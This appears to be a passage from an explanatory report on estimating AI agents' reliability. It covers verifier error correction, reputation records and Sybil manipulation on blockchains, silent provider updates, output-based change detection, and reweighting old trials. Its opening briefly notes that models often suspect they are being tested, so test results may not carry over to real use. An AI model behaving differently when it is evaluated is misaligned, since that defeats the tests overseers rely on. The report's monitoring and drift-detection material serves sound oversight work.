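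Old jobs with known solutions are another easy source of trials, if the agent can't look the solutions up. However, models often suspect they are being tested, so test results may not carry over to real use. This suspicion is also a problem for the kind of oversight discussed in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### When the verifier is wrong

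All these calculations treat a recorded success as a real one. Suppose instead that a verifier passes 95% of good work and 20% of bad work. The pass rate it reports for an agent with true success rate p is

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.80, because the good work the verifier rejects balances the bad work it accepts. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time gets 0.425. The verifier's pass rate therefore understates the kind of weakness the delegator is looking for. Comparing the verifier's overall pass rate with an expert's on routine work wouldn't expose the problem if the agent succeeds at about 80% of that work.

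If the verifier passes a share *a* of good work and a share *b* of bad work, the correction is

true rate = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b)

For the weaker agent, this gives (0.425 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.30. The correction also magnifies chance variation, so at that success rate the delegator needs about twice as many trials as with an error-free verifier to get the same precision. If the verifier passed 80% of good work and 50% of bad work, the delegator would need about 13 times as many.

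This correction can give impossible results when the record is small. One pass in ten, for example, would give a corrected rate of −0.13. A safer method includes the verifier's error rates in the Bayesian calculation and restricts the true rate to between 0 and 1. If this verifier had recorded the coding agent's three passes in ten debugging jobs, the posterior mean would fall from 0.333 to about 0.22.

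The delegator must also estimate *a* and *b* by having someone more reliable than the verifier recheck a sample of the work. The sample should include work that the verifier passed, to find false passes. If the estimate of *b* comes from 20 pieces of bad work, its standard error is about 9 percentage points, which alone makes the corrected debugging rate uncertain by about 8 points, however many trials the agent completes. The error rates may also differ between kinds of task. For example, a test suite that catches most bad edits could easily miss a debugging "fix" that only hides the symptom.

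Ge and colleagues note that some tests in coding benchmarks check for things the task description never mentions, while others let inadequate solutions pass. They cite research that found that such flaws can misstate agents' performance by up to 100%. Chishti and colleagues likewise warn that expert reviewers disagree and automated tools raise false alarms, and they want reputation systems to account for each verifier's reliability.

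### Records from other users

If fifty users each run four debugging trials, the combined 200 trials are enough for a fairly precise estimate, provided they are all comparable. They often aren't, because users have different codebases, prompts and tools. The earlier limit on borrowed evidence therefore applies. If the agent's success rate typically differs between users by 15 percentage points, even an unlimited number of other people's trials is worth only about eight of one's own. Shared trials are still valuable to a user who has run none, but only if the records include enough context to identify the relevant ones.

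A recipient also needs a way to check the outcomes. Xia and Wang point out that when a program has verified a result, it doesn't matter who passes the record on. If each record includes enough material to repeat the check, the recipient can test a sample. If someone had falsified a fifth of the records, rechecking ten at random would expose them about 89% of the time.

Rechecking can't reveal records that someone has left out, a risk Xia and Wang also mention. If an agent succeeds at 30% of its jobs and its owner shares every success but only half the failures, its apparent success rate is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%, although every shared record is true. Genuine records can also mislead a recipient who uses an agent's record on easy skills to estimate its competence at others without requiring direct evidence. In Xia and Wang's tests, an attack that exploited this raised routing regret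 from 0 to 0.94.

The largest attempt at shared records so far is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) made the skill, task and rating optional in each piece of feedback. In the version now in use, feedback consists of a number and two free-form tags, with an optional link to a file that can name the task and include proof of payment. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) lists "liveness", "trust", "quality" and "helpfulness" among the common tags. These describe what the reviewer was rating rather than the type of task, so a delegator can't use them to separate debugging jobs from edits.

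In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the feedback stored on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 records. They looked for *Sybil* behaviour, in which one party uses many accounts to pose as independent reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose score they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
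| Rated agents with no valid feedback once their reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the scores can't serve as a measure of trust. One reviewer's number may measure uptime and another's quality, a single extreme rating can move an agent's average, and few records link to an interaction that anyone can check. The standard provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, which could address the last problem, but the researchers found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks. Each agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so someone could buy an identity with a good record and run a different agent under it.

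The AgentReputation proposal by Chishti and colleagues would record much more of what a delegator needs. Each entry lists the agent, the task, the verification method and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. However, strength is only a ranking, with expert review above automated tests, and correcting a pass rate requires the verifier's two error rates. Without them, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time could have a pass rate of 42.5% under the lenient verifier and look better than an agent that succeeds 40% of the time and is checked by a flawless expert.

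Neither ERC-8004's feedback nor AgentReputation's entries have a standard field for the model snapshot. A delegator who finds a hundred verified debugging successes under an agent's name can't tell from the standard fields whether the agent still runs the same model.

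## Handling changes to the model behind an agent

A hundred verified debugging successes help predict how the next job will go only if much the same agent does it. When a delegator rents a model over the internet, the provider can change the model's weights, the system around the model, or the hardware and software that run it without changing the product name.

### What can change under the same name

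*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. Further training changes them, as does *quantization*, which stores them less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. A provider can also switch a product name to an entirely different model.

Changes to prompts, routing, filters or tools can alter an agent even when its model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic first lowered the default reasoning effort. A bug then made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Later, a new instruction to keep answers short made its code worse. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss from that instruction, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set, two models scored 3% lower on one test. The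 models that Anthropic serves directly to developers were unaffected, so testing the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

The hardware and software that run a model also affect its output, partly because they round numbers differently. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which one model's score on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs, with the weights, prompts and hardware held fixed. Some of this variation came from default settings that a user could correct. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) also found differences of several points, although the ranking of models stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of serving program and benchmark.

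Faults in serving a model can be hard to recognise. InfoQ (2025) reports that misconfigured servers corrupted some output from Claude models in late August and early September 2025, while a compiler bug affected another Claude model for almost two weeks. A separate routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. The symptoms differed between platforms, so no single cause was apparent from users' complaints. Anthropic's public record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

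A *silent update* is a change to a deployed system's behaviour that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The lower reasoning effort in Claude Code doesn't qualify, because Anthropic announced it inside the product. But a delegator who missed the announcement would still have been mixing trials of two different agents.

### What providers disclose

The simplest protection is to *pin* a snapshot, which means requesting one fixed version of a model by its full name. The alternative is an *alias*, a general name that the provider can point at newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked how far nine model developers support this, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek:

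| What the developer offers | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Documentation of snapshots that users can pin | 5 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

The model behind an alias can change often. Over nineteen months, the model behind "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases. A delegator who recorded only that name would have pooled trials from several different models.

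Release notes help only partly. Eight of the nine developers publish them, but at most four document changes in how existing versions behave. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot is answering at a given time, so experience with the chatbot may not apply to an agent built on the developer's programming interface.

Pinning also doesn't keep everything around the weights constant. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't, so the same OpenAI model can behave differently on the two. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, offered the strongest guarantee that Abraham and Bucknall found. It labels each version with a *content hash*, a code computed from the files, which lets a user check that the current version is identical to the one tested earlier.

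These scores measure public disclosure, so a developer that publishes little might still keep its models stable. One person assigned the scores, though a co-author then checked them against the evidence. It makes sense for a delegator to pin a model snapshot where possible and log the full model name returned with each response, while treating that name as the provider's unverified claim.

Pinned snapshots also expire. If the provider gives notice, the delegator can run the old and new versions on the same jobs to find differences before switching.

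### Detecting a change from outside

A delegator can look for undisclosed changes by sending the same request repeatedly and comparing the responses. Language models produce text in small pieces called *tokens*, and choose each one from a list of candidates with probabilities. The logarithms of those probabilities reveal much more than the chosen token does. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to build a very cheap test:

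1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. Repeat this N times.
2. Do the same later, and average each candidate's log-probability within each batch. If a candidate is missing from a response, use the lowest log-probability in that response.
3. Compute the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

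S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

Here n is the number of different candidates seen. If there are two, with averages of −0.50 and −1.20 before and −0.62 and −1.00 after, then S is (0.12 + 0.20)/2 = 0.16.

An unchanged model would rarely give an S of exactly zero, because its log-probabilities fluctuate. Servers process requests in groups of varying size, and successive requests may go to different chips. A permutation test, like the earlier one on app labels, can be used to check whether 0.16 is more than this noise. The tester repeatedly splits all 2N responses at random into two batches of N and recomputes S. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.16, the p-value is 0.012, and noise is an unlikely explanation.

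Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on five small models that they had altered in known ways, such as by training them further or removing some of their weights. About 92% of the time, S was larger when they compared the original model with an altered one than when they compared the original with itself. Running the test hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices. Repeatedly asking a model 100 algebra questions detected changes slightly less well and would cost $332.

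They then monitored 189 *endpoints*, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights don't change, but the companies that host these models can alter how they run them or what they serve. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but that doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.27 per endpoint per year. The rest had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.08 per endpoint per year.

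For the field results, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the p-value with a stricter rule that flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This should exclude most false alarms, but it also means missing small changes. They had no independent record of the true changes, and the two hosting companies that replied to their questions wouldn't give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

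The method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of reachable endpoints returned on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement by searching for prompts on which two candidate tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two tokens. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one token disappears from the responses. They detected lasting changes this way at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The host's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for a Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model.

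Both methods build on *model equality testing*, which compares samples of longer responses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial versions of four Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave measurably different output. Someone who has a trusted copy of a model can use this approach to check an endpoint from the first day, whereas monitoring over time only shows whether the endpoint has changed since monitoring began.

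### Changed output and changed success

A detected change in output is a reason to retest an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's success rate has changed. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems. In some pairs with very different outputs, both endpoints were almost always wrong, but in different ways.

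A one-letter request sent straight to the model can also miss changes that affect the agent. It can't reveal a broken tool or a new instruction in the scaffold, and it can miss a change that only makes long answers shorter, because the first token may stay the same.

Even when an update changes an agent's success rate, it may do so on only one kind of task. Suppose an update keeps the coding agent's success rate on edits at 90% but reduces its success rate on long debugging jobs from 30% to zero. On the usual mix of nine edits to one debugging job, the overall rate falls from 84% to 81%. Reliably detecting a drop that small would take about 2,500 trials before the update and 2,500 after it. But ten debugging jobs after the update would be enough to signal a problem, because an agent that still succeeded at 30% of them would fail all ten less than 3% of the time.

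Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend testing each kind of work separately for this reason. They gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but tasks that required structured JSON output often failed in new ways. Their test was small and manual, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

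Kaplan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, after deliberately training two small models on harmful advice. The resulting change in behaviour was concentrated in particular traits, so a single overall score would have missed it. One model showed almost no sign of the change when it reasoned before answering, but showed it clearly when reasoning was off. A delegator should therefore test an agent at the same reasoning setting it will use for the real work.

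Kaplan also compares each model with itself before looking for changes, to learn how much results vary by chance. A delegator can do this by running a fixed set of old jobs twice before any update and counting how many results flip between pass and fail. The delegator can then run the set again after an alarm. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term *negative flip* for an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

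Suppose nine results flip after an alarm, eight of them from pass to fail. If the agent's success rate on every job were unchanged, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and eight or more of the nine would go from pass to fail only about 2% of the time (10 in 512). Comparing results on the same jobs is more sensitive than comparing success rates on different jobs, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

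The verifier needs the same check if it is a language model. The earlier verifier passed 95% of good work and 20% of bad work. If an update made it pass 50% of bad work, the recorded pass rate of an agent that still succeeds at 30% of its jobs would rise from 42.5% to 63.5%. Having the verifier re-mark a saved sample of old work would expose this.

### How far results move between versions

The best available measurement of how much scores change between model releases comes from a July 2026 audit. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open-weight model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five sets of questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, the score on a set rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 points expected by chance. Of these changes, 47.5%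 were declines.

An average over the five sets would have hidden most of this. Between its second and third generations, Gemma's score rose by about 35 points on one fairness set but changed by only 1 to 6 points on each of the others. The audit tested models that are small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters, on short questions instead of agent tasks. It also compared full, publicly named releases, and some of the newer models were larger than the ones they replaced. A minor update to a large commercial model may well have less effect, so 8 points is only a rough guide to what a delegator should expect.

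The behaviour behind an alias has also changed markedly within months. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured how often ChatGPT models encourage or resist delusional thinking in long conversations. When they tested the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice, two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed. Some change was to be expected, because OpenAI provides this alias to give developers the model currently used in ChatGPT.

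More worryingly, results can change even with a model snapshot that is supposed to be fixed. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to judge an agent that was learning which of 11 prompting styles to use. The experiment measured how strongly the styles learned on one kind of task carried over to another. In May 2026, all eight runs showed strong carry-over, with an average score of 1.18 (anything above 0.5 counts as strong). In June, eight runs with the same set-up all scored exactly zero.

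Liu attributes the reversal to a silent update. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only eight runs a month, but its cause is much less certain. Both batches went through a reseller, which may have switched models without OpenAI changing anything. On 27 June, ten runs through another reseller showed strong carry-over again. Each of the eight June runs in the original comparison also gave two readings of exactly zero, which could mean that the judge's responses had stopped reaching the experiment, leaving the agent with nothing to learn from. The case shows that results from a model with a fixed name can become impossible to reproduce within weeks, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI altered the snapshot. The experiment also measured a judge's preferences, not success at tasks. A delegator who buys access through a reseller should record which one, because the reseller can also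 change the agent.

Some claims that a model's behavior changed while its name stayed the same are mistaken. Chishti and colleagues cite a well-known finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and they say this happened without a version change. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the finding compared two explicitly different versions.

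### Keeping, discounting or discarding old trials

Once a delegator knows or suspects that an agent has changed, they have to decide how much its old record still counts. Suppose an agent had completed 180 of 200 jobs before a change and has completed 6 of 10 since, all of the same kind. Multiplying the old successes and failures by a weight w before adding them to the new ones gives

Beta(1 + 180w + 6, 1 + 20w + 4)

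A weight of 1 keeps the old record in full, and a weight of 0 discards it.

| Weight on old trials | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keep) | Beta(187, 25) | 0.88 | 0.02 | more than 99% |
| 0.1 (discount) | Beta(25, 7) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 43% |
| 0 (discard) | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 0.14 | 5% |

At the earlier break-even point of 80%, the weight given to old trials determines whether the agent keeps its work. Keeping all the old trials at full weight is the riskiest option, because 200 old trials far outweigh ten new ones and the small standard deviation makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

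The new results themselves say something about whether the rate has changed. The marginal likelihoods used earlier to compare edits with debugging jobs apply here too:

same rate: 186! × 24! / 211!

changed rate: (180! × 20! / 201!) × (6! × 4! / 11!)

The second is about 6.3 times the first, so the results favour a changed rate by about 6.3 to 1. The probability that the rate changed also depends on how likely a change was before seeing the results. The last column below averages the estimates from keeping and discarding the earlier results, weighting each by the probability that it is right.

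| Chance of a changed rate before the ten trials | Chance after them | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 61% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 86% | 0.62 |

If the only sign of a change is a slight shift in output, roughly the first row is reasonable, and the agent is still just above the break-even point. If the provider has announced a new model, the last row is closer. The figure of 6.3 also assumes that a changed rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but most updates probably leave an agent near its old rate. If the new rate's starting distribution is instead the old record at a weight of 0.1, the ratio falls to about 3.1 to 1.

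Before the ten new trials, that weight gives Beta(19, 3), which has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so it suits someone who expects an update to move the success rate by roughly that much. If the agent's earlier updates typically moved its rate by 10 points, the formula used for borrowing between tasks counts the old record as 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1² − 1 = 8 trials, and the estimate after the ten new trials is 0.73.

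As with borrowing, fixing the number of trials the old record is worth is safer than fixing its weight. These methods are for a sudden change at a known time. For gradual change, the usual method is steady forgetting, such as Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor.

Discounted trials should stay in the log, because an old version can return. For example, a bug made Claude Code discard its reasoning for about two weeks before Anthropic fixed it. After the fix, trials from before the bug were again among the best evidence about that aspect of the agent, and only trials from the affected sessions needed to be left out.

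### When the evidence is split into many cells

A delegator who keeps a single count for an agent can restart it quickly after a model change. If the agent does 20 jobs a day, it will have 96 new trials within five days, enough for a 95% interval of about ±0.1. If the delegator keeps 24 separate cells, each needs its own 96 trials, and collecting all 2,304 takes about 115 days even when the work is evenly spread. A new release behind "deepseek-chat" arrived about every two months, so a delegator who discarded all earlier trials at each release would have only about 50 per cell when the next one came.

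Trials lost to a model change take longest to replace for rare kinds of work, and they are often the ones the delegator most needed. Debugging, for example, is a tenth of the coding agent's work, so replacing its ten debugging trials takes about 100 jobs.

Much of the old evidence is about the tasks, however, and updating one agent doesn't change how hard they are for others. With the simplest feature model described earlier, σ(ability − difficulty), the delegator can keep the difficulty estimates and relearn only the agent's ability. To do this, the delegator records the updated agent as a new agent and keeps using the old version's trials to help estimate task difficulty.

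Take the coding agent's success rates of 90% on edits and 30% on debugging, and set its old ability to 0. Edits then have a difficulty of −2.20 and debugging jobs 0.85. After an update, suppose the agent completes 6 of 10 edits and hasn't yet tried any debugging. If the prior for its new ability is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable value satisfies

ability = 6 − 10 × σ(ability + 2.20)

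The solution is about −1.24, which lowers predicted success from 90% to 72% on edits and from 30% to 11% on debugging. With separate counts, the debugging estimate would have stayed at 30% if the delegator kept the old trials, or reset to 50% if they discarded them. Both figures would be too high if the update had made the agent worse at programming in general.

The update may instead have affected only edits. To allow for that, the delegator can divide the uncertainty equally between a change in general ability and a separate change for each kind of task. Half of the −1.24 shift then carries over to debugging, and the debugging prediction becomes 19%. This is the safer assumption because Gemma's scores moved so unevenly, and the delegator can check it with a few debugging jobs.

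The same approach can preserve more of the earlier estimates when the delegator knows which part of the agent changed. Suppose ability is the sum of a model term, a scaffold term and a term for their pairing. If the model changes, the delegator must re-estimate the model and pairing terms but can still use evidence about the scaffold from other agents. If the scaffold changes and the model snapshot stays the same, the delegator can keep the model term. Task difficulties need re-estimating only if the tasks or the verifier change, or if new agents start failing tasks previously estimated to be easy.
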